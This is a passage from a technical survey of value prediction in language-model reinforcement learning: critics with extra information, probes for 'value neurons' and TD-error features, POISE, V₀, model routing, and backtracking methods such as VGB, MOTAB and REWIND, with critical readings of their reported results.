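| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The errors fell by more than half. However, the test was small, and the ordinary critic was a weak baseline because its error of 0.29 is worse than always predicting 0.5 would give.

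At λ = 0, PPO scored 29.3% on AIME 2025 with the better-informed critic and 11.5% with an ordinary one, while GRPO scored 19.0%. At λ = 0.99 the extra information made almost no difference, which supports the suspicion that GenAC's choice of λ = 1 hid much of its critic's value. Manvi and colleagues trained the policy on only 1,024 answers and kept the critic fixed. Their critic had also learned from many earlier answers that GRPO didn't use, so the comparison with GRPO is uneven.

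*Privy to the Foil* (2026) also treats value prediction as a problem of missing information. Its critic receives other graded answers along with the partial answer. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the paper reports better predictions and better policies than with critics that see only the partial answer.

Extra information and reasoning can partly replace each other in a critic. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a policy to fill in Sudoku grids one cell at a time. To judge a move, an ordinary critic has to work out whether the grid still has a solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. Giving the critic the completed grid removes that work, and Sudoku benefited more from extra information than any other task they tried. A critic that reasons might solve the puzzle itself, and they suggest such critics as future work. But reasoning about one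 partial answer cannot reveal exactly how often this policy succeeds from that point, whereas other attempts at the same problem provide direct evidence.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic that writes an evaluation instead of giving a number. The critic describes what is likely to follow from an action and explains whether the action was good, and the policy learns from revisions based on that evaluation.

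*Trust the Critic More* keeps GenAC's idea of asking a language model for a score but drops the reasoning. One model serves as both policy and critic, and the critic answers with a number from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, using at most four tokens. If the policy has solved a problem before, the critic's prompt includes that solution. Including it lowered the critic's error at all four checkpoints tested.

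The method then relies on these predictions far more heavily than GenAC does. The policy writes 10,000 tokens from a point partway through an earlier answer, and the critic's prediction at the end of that passage replaces the final reward. The method makes this substitution only on problems where the critic's recent error is low. On other problems, the policy finishes the answer and receives the actual reward.

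On olympiad proofs, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way peaked at 20.6%, compared with 18.5% for GRPO. It passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating answers, not counting the critic's own computation. When the researchers stopped checking the critic's accuracy problem by problem, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% in ten steps, while a similar run that kept the check reached 15.3%.

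## Do language models already predict their own reward?

The critics in the previous section were language models that had to process each unfinished answer to score it. The policy has already processed the same text while writing it, so its hidden states may contain a prediction of the reward. If so, developers could extract that prediction without training a second large model.

This idea covers three claims, each stronger than the last:

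- Decoding: an observer can predict the reward from the model's hidden states.
- Use: the model's own choices depend on that prediction.
- Learning: the gap between predicted and actual reward changes the model's later predictions and choices.

Decoding alone reveals little about how the model works. Question length also helps predict whether a model will answer correctly, but it is not the model's estimate of its chances of doing so.

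### Training a probe

A probe is a small predictor that takes a model's hidden states as input. Researchers freeze the language model, have it answer a set of problems, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They pair each recording with the reward the answer earned. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results:

V̂ = w · h + b

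Training the probe adjusts only w and b. If the probe predicts rewards on new problems, the hidden states must already contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. An ordinary critic can learn to compute that information, because training changes all its layers.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used a slightly larger probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They trained it to reduce TD errors, that is, to bring each prediction closer to the next one and the last prediction closer to the reward.

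Their reason for expecting to find a value comes from a formula for an idealised policy, one that is optimal when training also rewards varied choices:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here τ sets the strength of the bonus for variety. A policy that satisfied this equation would have to represent how good each choice is compared with the average. But its probabilities would depend only on the difference between Q and V, so the equation doesn't show that the model represents V itself. Xu and colleagues offer the equation only as motivation.

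### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues call each number in the hidden state a neuron, and Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 at each layer. To find which neurons the probe needed, they ranked them by the total size of their weights in the probe and removed the lowest-ranked. The probe predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons as with all of them. Xu and colleagues named the remaining ones value neurons.

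They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a problem the model goes on to solve than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe made these predictions before the model had written anything:

| Predictor | Average AUC, four models on two benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on all neurons | 0.60 |
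| Model states its confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

The value neurons were better predictors than the model's stated confidence but only slightly better than question length, and on the smallest model question length did better on both benchmarks. The value-neuron result also uses the best number of neurons for each case, which may inflate it. With 80% of MATH500 used for training, only about 100 problems remain for testing, so a single AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.05.

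The AUC was mostly above 0.8 on another set of mathematics problems when measured after the model had finished its answer. At that point, the task is closer to checking an answer than to predicting one.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to create these neurons. When Qwen2.5-7B is compared with either of two models trained from it with reinforcement learning, about 44% of the top 1% of neurons are the same. Random sets of that size would share about 1%. Still, more than half of the top neurons differ after training.

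### Switching the neurons off

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model depends on its value neurons by setting the top 1% in one layer to zero while it solved MATH500 problems. For comparison, they zeroed random neurons, neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next token, and neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that considers both weights and activation sizes. The unmodified model scored 75.2%.

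| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The model clearly depends on these neurons, but they may do something other than represent value. Some neurons in language models have far larger activations than the rest, and zeroing a large activation disturbs the model more than zeroing a small one. The value probe takes raw activations as input, so it may favour high-activation neurons. Xu and colleagues describe this overlap as an unresolved confound. They also don't know whether probes trained on different answers would select the same neurons.

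They did compare value neurons with four kinds of unusually large or influential components in layer 2. Removing the most harmful kind lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, while removing value neurons lowered it by 38.2. This makes the simplest version of the objection less likely. However, some of these components typically involve only a handful of neurons, so the comparison is unequal. A better control would zero the 1% of neurons with the largest average activation.

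Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on three reasoning tests, by 38 points on MATH500, 40 on grade-school word problems and 16 on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy changed by +3.6 and −3.0 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward.

Answer length is another possible explanation. If the damage gave every token a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a five-token factual answer would be unaffected 99.5% of the time, but a 700-token solution would be unaffected only about half the time. General damage would then look specific to reasoning. Testing a long task that needs little reasoning, such as copying a document, could help distinguish the two explanations.

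The experiment is therefore evidence that the model depends on these neurons, but not yet that it uses them as a value. If it did, raising the neurons' prediction without changing the text should make the model act as though success were more likely, for example by checking its work less. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of steering to future work and describe their own interventions as preliminary. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

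### "Dopamine neurons" and search

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track TD errors, and named them after dopamine neurons in animals. They split each solution into paragraphs and estimated the value at every boundary by sampling continuations. They took the change in value from one boundary to the next as the TD error, and trained a second probe to predict it from the average activity during the paragraph.

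The training and test sets included only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, so the task was mainly to tell large improvements from large mistakes, which is easier than judging every paragraph. Even so, the rank correlation between predicted and sampled TD errors averaged only 0.281 across layers. It was lower at the other thresholds tested, falling to 0.152 at a threshold of 0.1.

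In the published examples, the activity of one neuron, number 1,517 in layer 5, peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes an error. This pattern makes the analogy look stronger, but the plots show activity relative to the average over the entire response, so the plotted value at any point depends partly on text the model wrote later. The examples also come from a neuron that Xu and colleagues chose to illustrate the effect.

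The probe can still be useful as a process reward model. At each paragraph boundary, the language model wrote four candidates, and the system kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. These are average scores on MATH500 for three models:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most likely token at every step | 61.3% |
| Majority vote among full answers | 65.0% |
| Random candidate | 66.1% |
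| Candidate the model rates most likely correct | 67.3% |
| Candidate with the highest predicted TD error | 72.3% |

The probe beat the strongest alternative for each model by 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points, so most of the improvement came from one model. Some of the baseline results are also odd. On one model, majority voting scored 12.5 points lower than choosing candidates at random, although voting usually helps.

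A test on new problems is more encouraging. A probe trained on MATH500 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 90.7% with random choices to 94.4%.

### Learning from rewards in the prompt

A model never sees the reward while solving a MATH500 problem, so these experiments can't show whether it learns from rewards. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) used tasks that show the rewards in the prompt. Llama 3 70B played a short game 30 times. In each round it chose left or right to reach one of two states, then left or right again for a reward. The prompt recorded what had happened so far. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from that record.

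The 70-billion-parameter model often found the best choices, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed close to chance. Demircan and colleagues compared the larger model's choices with those of Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a value for each choice and corrects it by a fraction α of the TD error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers the choices available there. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a version that used only immediate rewards, and much better than the assumption that Llama repeats its past choices.

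The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's hidden states. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each hidden state from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Xu and colleagues examined neurons directly, but a single neuron can mix several concepts that a sparse autoencoder can separate. One feature in layer 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error from the fitted Q-learning model. Its activation also jumped when the rewards or the rules of the game changed unexpectedly.

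The correlation of 0.58 accounts for only a third of the variation, even though it was the best match among all features in all 80 layers. Interventions give stronger evidence. Turning off the TD feature made Llama play worse and less like Q-learning. Turning off the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make its choices less like Q-learning, but this is a weak control if that feature was barely active in the game. Forcing the TD feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the match between later features and the Q-values.

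Two further tasks gave similar results:

- In a 5 × 5 grid, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning program. It did better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Turning off four features whose correlations with the TD error were at least 0.75 made its predictions worse.
- In a random walk around a network of named points, there were no rewards, and Llama predicted the next point. Turning off one TD feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The most anyone could achieve was about 25%, because each point had four equally likely neighbours.

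The second task shows that these features need not be about reward. A TD error can also measure surprise about which places come next, and Demircan and colleagues suggest that this helps a model predict text.

This is the best evidence here that a model learns from a prediction error, though the learning happens only within a prompt. Demircan and colleagues altered the TD feature before every choice. A sharper test would be to raise it after one particular choice and check whether the model then made that choice more often. The researchers caution that their autoencoders are specific to each task, that they don't know which circuit computes the error, and that other models may behave differently.

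None of these experiments shows a model using an internal prediction error to change its own parameters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training software computes the advantages and applies the updates.

### POISE: a probe as the baseline

Training software can use a value decoded from a model whether or not the model itself uses it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduced POISE, which replaces PPO's critic with a linear probe. The probe's inputs are hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, plus the average uncertainty of the model's token choices. For Qwen3-4B, these total 5,123 numbers per answer.

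Using the end of the reasoning is a problem because a baseline must not depend on the answer being scored. If a probe could detect correct answers, subtracting its prediction would cancel their rewards.

POISE therefore samples two answers, y₁ and y₂, to each prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other. Given the prompt, the answers are independent, so the average of the product splits in two:

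E[ b(y₂) ∇log π(y₁) ] = E[ b(y₂) ] × E[ ∇log π(y₁) ] = 0

The last factor is zero, as in the earlier baseline proof.

The probe's training uses the same exchange. The probe learns to predict one answer's reward from the other answer's hidden states, so it estimates how often the policy solves the problem instead of grading the answer it was given. POISE computes the baselines before training the probe on the current batch, because that training pairs y₂'s hidden states with y₁'s reward. If the probe were trained first, y₁'s baseline would depend on y₁'s own reward.

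Suppose the model makes two attempts at the divisibility problem, and only the first succeeds. The probe predicts 0.35 from the first attempt's hidden states and 0.25 from the second's. POISE subtracts the other attempt's prediction from each reward, so the advantages are 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and 0 − 0.35 = −0.35. RLOO subtracts the other attempt's actual reward, which would give +1 and −1. If both attempts failed, RLOO would give 0 for each, while POISE would give −0.25 and −0.35.

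When Choi and colleagues removed the exchange and predicted each answer's baseline from its own hidden states, the average score on seven mathematics competitions fell from 50.1% to 40.7%. A version that used only the prompt's hidden states, and so needed just one answer per prompt, scored 47.5%.

### Where the probe's accuracy comes from

Choi and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with the average reward of eight answers to each problem:

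| Input to the probe | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.251 | 0.494 |
| Hidden states from the prompt | 0.234 | 0.569 |
| Uncertainty of token choices | 0.152 | 0.780 |
| Hidden states from the reasoning | 0.132 | 0.821 |
| Everything except length | 0.124 | 0.834 |

The probe predicted success much better from an attempt than from the prompt alone. Three averages of token uncertainty were nearly as informative as thousands of hidden-state values. The model's output probabilities therefore contain much of the information about its chance of success, and using them doesn't require access to its hidden states.

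The probe also had a lower error than a critic of the policy's size in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and a higher correlation in 18. The models included GPT-OSS-120B. But the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also had information from an attempt. Both trained on 4,096 examples, which is very few for training an entire language model. On one set of programming problems, the critic's correlation was only 0.056, so it had learned almost nothing.

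### What POISE saves and gains

POISE's small groups leave room for more prompts in each batch. For a batch of B answers, with m answers per prompt and a fixed baseline, Choi and colleagues show that the variance of the update is

Σ_w / B + m Σ_b / B

Σ_w measures how much updates vary between answers to the same prompt, and Σ_b measures how much the average update varies between prompts. Larger groups increase the Σ_b term. For the same 512 answers, POISE can train on 256 prompts, while a method that needs groups of eight answers can use only 64.

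Unlike a full-size critic, POISE adds little computation to training, because it uses hidden states that the policy already computes. The next table gives average scores over 17 benchmarks after training on mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.2% | 34.8% |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4% | 48.3% |
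| DAPO | 8 | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| PPO | 1 | 57.2% | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1% | 49.9% |

The probe beats RLOO by about 1.6 points on each model. This is the best evidence for the probe because the two methods differ only in their baselines. Its lead over PPO is less than a point, and on Qwen3-4B that lead comes entirely from two logic benchmarks, without which PPO would be slightly ahead. The probe's main advantage over PPO is therefore that it needs fewer computing resources.

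POISE makes one prediction for each answer, so it can't show which step caused a failure. Choi and colleagues suggest predictions for individual tokens as future work. They also haven't tested the method on rewards from human preferences or on long agent tasks.

### Predicting success from outside the model

A predictor can also do well without access to the policy's hidden states. *V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a policy will solve a new problem from a record of its successes and failures on other problems. A small language model turns each problem into a list of numbers, and a second network, designed to make predictions from tables, compares the new problem with the record. When the policy improves, V₀ needs an updated record but no further training.

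During its own training, V₀ could take a shortcut. If the record shows a strong policy, predicting success for every problem gives a fairly low error. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a loss that compares a solved problem i with an unsolved problem j from the same policy:

L_rank = −log σ(s_i − s_j)

Here, s is the score V₀ gives a problem, and σ converts the difference between scores into a probability. Raising every score for a strong policy by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged, so V₀ has to learn which problems are hard for that policy.

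They compared V₀ with a conventional value model trained alongside each policy. The AUC measures how well each method ranked the problems for the same policy:

| Policy | V₀, first pass through the data | Value model, first pass | V₀, all passes | Value model, all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.887 | 0.708 | 0.913 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 0.898 |
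| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.883 | 0.637 | 0.879 | 0.830 |

V₀ was most useful early on, before the conventional model had learned much about the policy. Its predictions help developers decide how many answers to sample for each problem, with fewer for those the policy will almost always or almost never solve. A follow-up, *V₀.₅* (2026), uses V₀'s prediction as a starting estimate for the baseline when there are only a few answers per prompt. Its updates were smaller and varied less in size than GRPO's.

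If an outside predictor such as V₀ can tell which problems a policy will solve, a probe that does the same from the policy's hidden states before the answer begins may only be detecting how hard the problem is. To show that the hidden states contain more than that, the probe would have to beat a strong outside predictor on the same problems. Xu and colleagues used question length, which is a much weaker baseline.

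### Choosing which model should answer

A predictor outside the language model can also predict reward-model scores to some extent. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and averaged the scores. For each language model, a linear predictor then estimated the average score from a general-purpose numerical summary of the prompt. The table shows the range of explained variance across the five language models for each of three reward models.

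| Reward model | All prompts | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 |

For InternLM, the predictor explained little of the variation within either category. Predictions across all prompts look better partly because the predictor can tell the categories apart.

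It is surprising that these scores are predictable, because reward models usually learn only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave those comparisons unchanged, so the average score on a prompt has no fixed meaning. Comparing two language models on the same prompt removes this ambiguity, because any such shift affects both equally.

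Hasanaliyev and colleagues use this comparison to decide which model should answer. For each prompt, the system chooses the model i with the highest

predicted reward of model i − λ × cost of model i

where λ here sets how much the cost matters and has nothing to do with GAE. For the same cost, this gave higher rewards than sending every prompt to one model. It did about as well as Zooter, an existing method that learns to predict the winning model directly. It is also easier to extend, since a new language model needs only its own predictor. The approach worked with right-or-wrong rewards on multiple-choice questions too.

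A model's average score can still be a poor guide to how good a single answer will be. Suppose one model always scores 5, while another scores 0 nine times out of ten and 60 once. The second model averages 6, so the system would choose it if the costs were equal, even though its answer would usually be worse.

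## Can a fall in predicted reward show where to revise an answer?

A model that goes back to fix a mistake while still writing has no reward to guide it, only changes in predicted reward. CodeRL used predicted success to choose where to cut finished programs, and the "dopamine neuron" probe used predicted TD errors to choose between paragraphs. In an unfinished answer, a sharp negative TD error could suggest how far back the model should go.

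In another invented attempt at the divisibility problem, the model counts 19 multiples of 5 instead of 20. The system has access only to the critic's values, not the true ones.

| Step | Critic's value after the step | TD error | True value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| 1. Adds the multiples of 3 to get 1,683 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.62 |
| 2. Counts 19 multiples of 5 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
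| 3. Adds them to get 950 | 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| 4. Subtracts 315 and gets 2,318 | 0.08 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

The critic's prediction falls most sharply at step 3, but that step is correct arithmetic based on a wrong count. The model has to restart before step 2, because if it restarts just before step 3, the wrong count is still there and it will probably write 950 again.

A better critic would catch this miscount sooner, but even an exact value can fall late. If the model usually recounts before using a number, its chances of a correct answer stay high after step 2 and fall only when it carries on without recounting. The value can also fall without any mistake, as when a weak model chooses a valid method that is too hard for it. Ordinary critics also rank possible next steps poorly, which is a more basic problem.

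A process reward model is better suited to finding the first false statement. In examples from *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), the error probability predicted by such a model becomes high at the first wrong step, even though the model was trained only on final outcomes. The paper's main method assumes that no later step repairs an earlier one, which isn't true of models that check their work.

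### A critic that is one step late

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse a critic whose prediction is always one step behind. It gives every possible next step the same value, so it can't help the model choose between them, but one step later it shows whether the choice was good. Their algorithm, VGB, uses this delayed information by letting the model delete its latest step.

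At each partial answer s, VGB either adds a step or removes one. Leaving out the random pauses that the proof requires, the probability of removing a step is

V̂(s) / ( V̂(s) + Σ_a π(a|s) V̂(s, a) )

V̂ is the critic's prediction, and the sum is its average prediction over the possible next steps. If that average equals the current prediction, VGB goes back with probability one half. In the example, the prediction after the miscount is 0.60. If the next steps average 0.25, VGB goes back with probability 0.60/0.85, or 71%. Going back removes the miscount. The expected TD error therefore determines how likely VGB is to go back.

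VGB is slow because half of its moves go backwards, even with a perfect critic. The number of moves in its main guarantee grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. When a method only moves forward, the critic's errors can build up as answers get longer, but VGB avoids this if an exact evaluator scores finished answers and the critic is always within a constant factor of the true value.

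Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on tasks such as balancing brackets and writing Python test cases. On the Python task, the lengths of VGB's outputs matched the correct distribution better than those of a forward-only method with the same critic (an error of 70 against 92). Both methods used the true reward at the end, so this test measured how representative the correct outputs were, not whether VGB found mistakes in reasoning.

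### MOTAB: return to the largest fall

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, use TD errors more directly, although only to create training data. In their method, MOTAB, a small student model writes a solution while a larger teacher model monitors it. The score for each step is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the teacher gives its n tokens:

V_T = exp( (1/n) Σ_i log π_T(token i) )

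MOTAB flags a step when its score falls below a boundary:

γ = γ₀ exp(−αH)

H is the teacher's uncertainty about what comes next, and γ₀ and α are constants. Greater uncertainty lowers the boundary, which gives the student more freedom where several continuations are reasonable. After flagging a step, MOTAB computes the change in score at each step so far:

δ_k = V_T(step k) − V_T(step k − 1)

The method returns to just before the step with the most negative δ, provided that the preceding step was above its own boundary, and the teacher continues from there. The training example contains the student's text up to the flagged step, the word "However," and the teacher's continuation, so the student can learn to change course after its own mistakes.

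In one published example, the student has to find the minimum of x² − 2x for x between −2 and a:

| Student's step | Score | Boundary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the vertex at x = 1 | 0.86 | 0.58 | – |
| Lists the points to check | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Says it must determine whether a is at least 1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | −0.20 |

MOTAB flags the last step, but the score fell most at the step before it, and MOTAB returns to the point just before that earlier step. Yet neither step contains a mathematical error. The student had listed the right points and was about to consider the two cases, which the teacher then did.

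This can happen because V_T measures how likely the teacher would be to write the step, not predicted reward. An unusual but correct step can therefore score poorly, and a serious error can score well. For example, if the teacher gives one wrong digit in a 100-token step a probability of 0.001 and each of the other 99 tokens a probability of 0.99, the step still scores 0.92. MOTAB borrows the form of the TD error, but its results are only indirect evidence about critics.

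The ablations used Qwen3-32B as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The table gives accuracy with one attempt per problem:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTAB | 34.2% | 31.7% | 85.6% |
| Fixed boundary | 32.5% | 29.2% | 84.0% |
| Student's abandoned steps left out | 32.1% | 29.6% | 83.6% |
| Teacher takes over without going back | 30.8% | 27.9% | 82.8% |

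Going back to an earlier step made the most difference in the ablation, although the 3.3-point effect on AIME 2024 is only eight of 240 attempts. The ablation also doesn't show that the largest fall is the right place to return to. Testing that would require comparing MOTAB with going back to a random earlier step, or always going back two steps. Wang and colleagues found that many interventions went back more than one step, but this doesn't show where the mistakes were.

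The closest competing method, speculative knowledge distillation, replaces a student's step as soon as the teacher assigns it too low a probability. Its best score on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 was 27.5%, well below MOTAB's, and each test needed a different setting to reach it. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, MOTAB's lead shrank to 0.4 points on AIME 2024 and 2.5 on AIME 2025. In a separate test with a smaller teacher and student, MOTAB did about as well as a method that trains on the student's own answers without backtracking. The other method needs more memory and requires both models to share a vocabulary.

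Keeping the student's own errors in the training text may be important. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial errors instead, and the models did not learn to correct themselves.

### REWIND: use uncertainty instead of value

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REWIND*, choose where to revise without a critic, a teacher or extra training. They use the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

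H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each MATH500 problem 20 times, the mean entropy of its wrong answers was on average 112% higher than that of its correct answers to the same problem. This shows that entropy helps predict whether an answer is wrong, but not where the error is.

REWIND finds the token with the highest entropy, then finds where entropy rose most between five tokens before that peak and the peak itself. It cuts the answer at a nearby line break or punctuation mark before that rise, and the model rewrites everything after the cut. REWIND keeps or rejects the new ending using a score based on the model's own probabilities. The cut is always within 15 tokens of the peak, so REWIND can't return to a premise from several paragraphs earlier unless that premise also caused a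 peak.

The main baseline already rewrites answers from random points, ten times in each of 16 blocks. REWIND adds one targeted rewrite per block. Ding and colleagues compared it with other ways of choosing the extra cut:

| Extra rewrite in each block | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| From a random punctuation mark or line break | 73.2% |
| From the entropy peak | 74.2% |
| From a random point in the window before the peak | 75.2% |
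| From the largest rise in that window (REWIND) | 77.6% |

Each extra rewrite used the same boundary rule, so the 4.4-point gain over a random cut came from targeting. The 2.4-point gap between the last two rows is less certain, because the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 1.6 points for REWIND and 2.0 for the baseline. Searching before the peak may help mainly because it removes a little more text.

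These experiments do not compare a trained critic with entropy. REWIND compares uncertainty with random cuts, MOTAB compares a likelihood score with not going back, and VGB's forward-only baseline can't revise earlier steps. A direct comparison would restart the same unfinished answers at points chosen by value, by entropy and at random, with the same number of rewrites for each method. Restarting just before the first known error would show how much any method of choosing the restart point could gain.

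### Finding an error is different from correcting it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 solutions to tasks such as sorting words and doing arithmetic, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the right location or correctly reported no mistake in only 53% of cases. When the researchers supplied the location and had a model restart there, accuracy rose on all five tasks. Restarting at the true location helped more than restarting at a random one.

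Those models are old, and more recent work shows that correction can be the harder part. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied 85 wrong student answers to problems that a teacher model could usually solve. The teacher continued each answer from eight points. Its success rate fell from 82% at the beginning to 29% near the end, while the share of continuations that reached the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. On correct student answers, the teacher's success rate never fell below 93%, so the length of the text doesn't explain the decline.

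The teacher could still recognise mistakes. When it was asked to list errors in the student's text, 73–81% of those it flagged were real, even where it rarely finished the problem correctly. This supports restarting, as MOTAB does, before the teacher has read too much faulty reasoning.

Another option is to keep the mistake and explain it in a critique. When the student rewrote its solution after receiving a critique, the teacher, which also saw the critique, succeeded in 67% of continuations from a late point in the rewrite, compared with 14% from the same relative point in the original answer. The critique included the correct answer, though, so critiques from an ordinary critic might help much less.

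REWIND's failures also suggest that finding where an answer goes wrong isn't enough to fix it. On MATH500, 7.6% of all problems ended in a confident error without a clear entropy spike. Another 14.8% had a spike, but the rewrite still failed. Ding and colleagues call the errors in the second group detected, although they had no labels to show that the spike was at the mistake.

### Does asking a model to reconsider help?

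*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested revision without an outside signal. Five language models answered each question, then were given the question again with their first answer and either kept or changed it. As a control, the models answered the question again without being given their first answer. The researchers repeated each test ten times.

In one objective task, the model chose the reasoning that best explained a given answer for each of 709 mathematics questions. In the subjective task, it predicted the reviewer's rating, from 1 to 10, for each of 908 film reviews. The table gives accuracy for mathematics and mean squared error (lower is better) for ratings.

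| Model | Maths, answers afresh | Maths, revises | Ratings, answers afresh | Ratings, revises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8% | 74.2% | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7% | 76.2% | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.9% | 1.59 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 79.2% | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 1.81 | 1.96 |

On mathematics, the only statistically significant difference was Claude's decline. On ratings, all five models became significantly worse. On a third task, about the order of events, results were mostly neutral, but Claude improved from 53.0% to 54.8%. That gain is statistically significant in the paper's table, although the text reports no such gains.

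Tao and colleagues measure the changes in bits of information. If the probability of the correct answer changes from p₁ to p₂, the gain is log₂(p₂/p₁) bits, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is a gain of 0.26 bits. For ratings, they use half the logarithm of the ratio of squared errors, and by this measure Claude lost about 0.18 bits. The gains were close to zero on mathematics and negative on ratings.

They argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer because the answer contains no outside information. This is true for an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from the question. A real model can still gain from more computation, such as checking a sum it guessed. Without outside information, the human participants still improved from 83% to 88% on mathematics, so the lack of it can't be the whole explanation.

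The prompt's wording may also have encouraged needless changes, because it asked models to agree or disagree with an earlier answer. A neutral prompt, which asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, reduced the harm on ratings but didn't remove it.

In another test, the researchers told each model whether its first answer to a mathematics question was right. Without this feedback, the models had revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly detect their errors. When told an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of them, Claude 37% and GPT-4o 33%. Llama and Mistral corrected only 17%, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the other three options at random. The models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right, which accounted for much of the benefit of this feedback.

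Reasoning models also backtrack without being prompted. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that early, isolated corrections often accompany correct answers, while later clusters of corrections are associated with wrong ones. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in hidden states instead of text. The model changed its preferred answer in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. Neither result shows that backtracking caused the differences in accuracy, because the models themselves determined when it occurred.

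### How false alarms make revision harmful

Let a be the share of answers that are correct before revision. A detector flags a share d of the wrong answers, and revision repairs a share r of those. It also flags a share f of the correct answers, and revision breaks a share h of those. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)dr − afh

When 80% of answers are correct, there are four correct answers for every wrong one, so revision helps only if dr is more than four times fh.

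Revision can lower accuracy even when the detector is 3.5 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a correct one. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct. The detector flags 70% of the wrong answers, or 140, and revision corrects 40% of those, or 56. It also flags 20% of the correct answers, or 160, and revision makes half of those wrong, or 80. Accuracy falls from 80% to 77.6%. With the other rates unchanged, revision would raise accuracy only if the detector flagged fewer than 14% of the correct answers.

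The same detector can help a weaker model:

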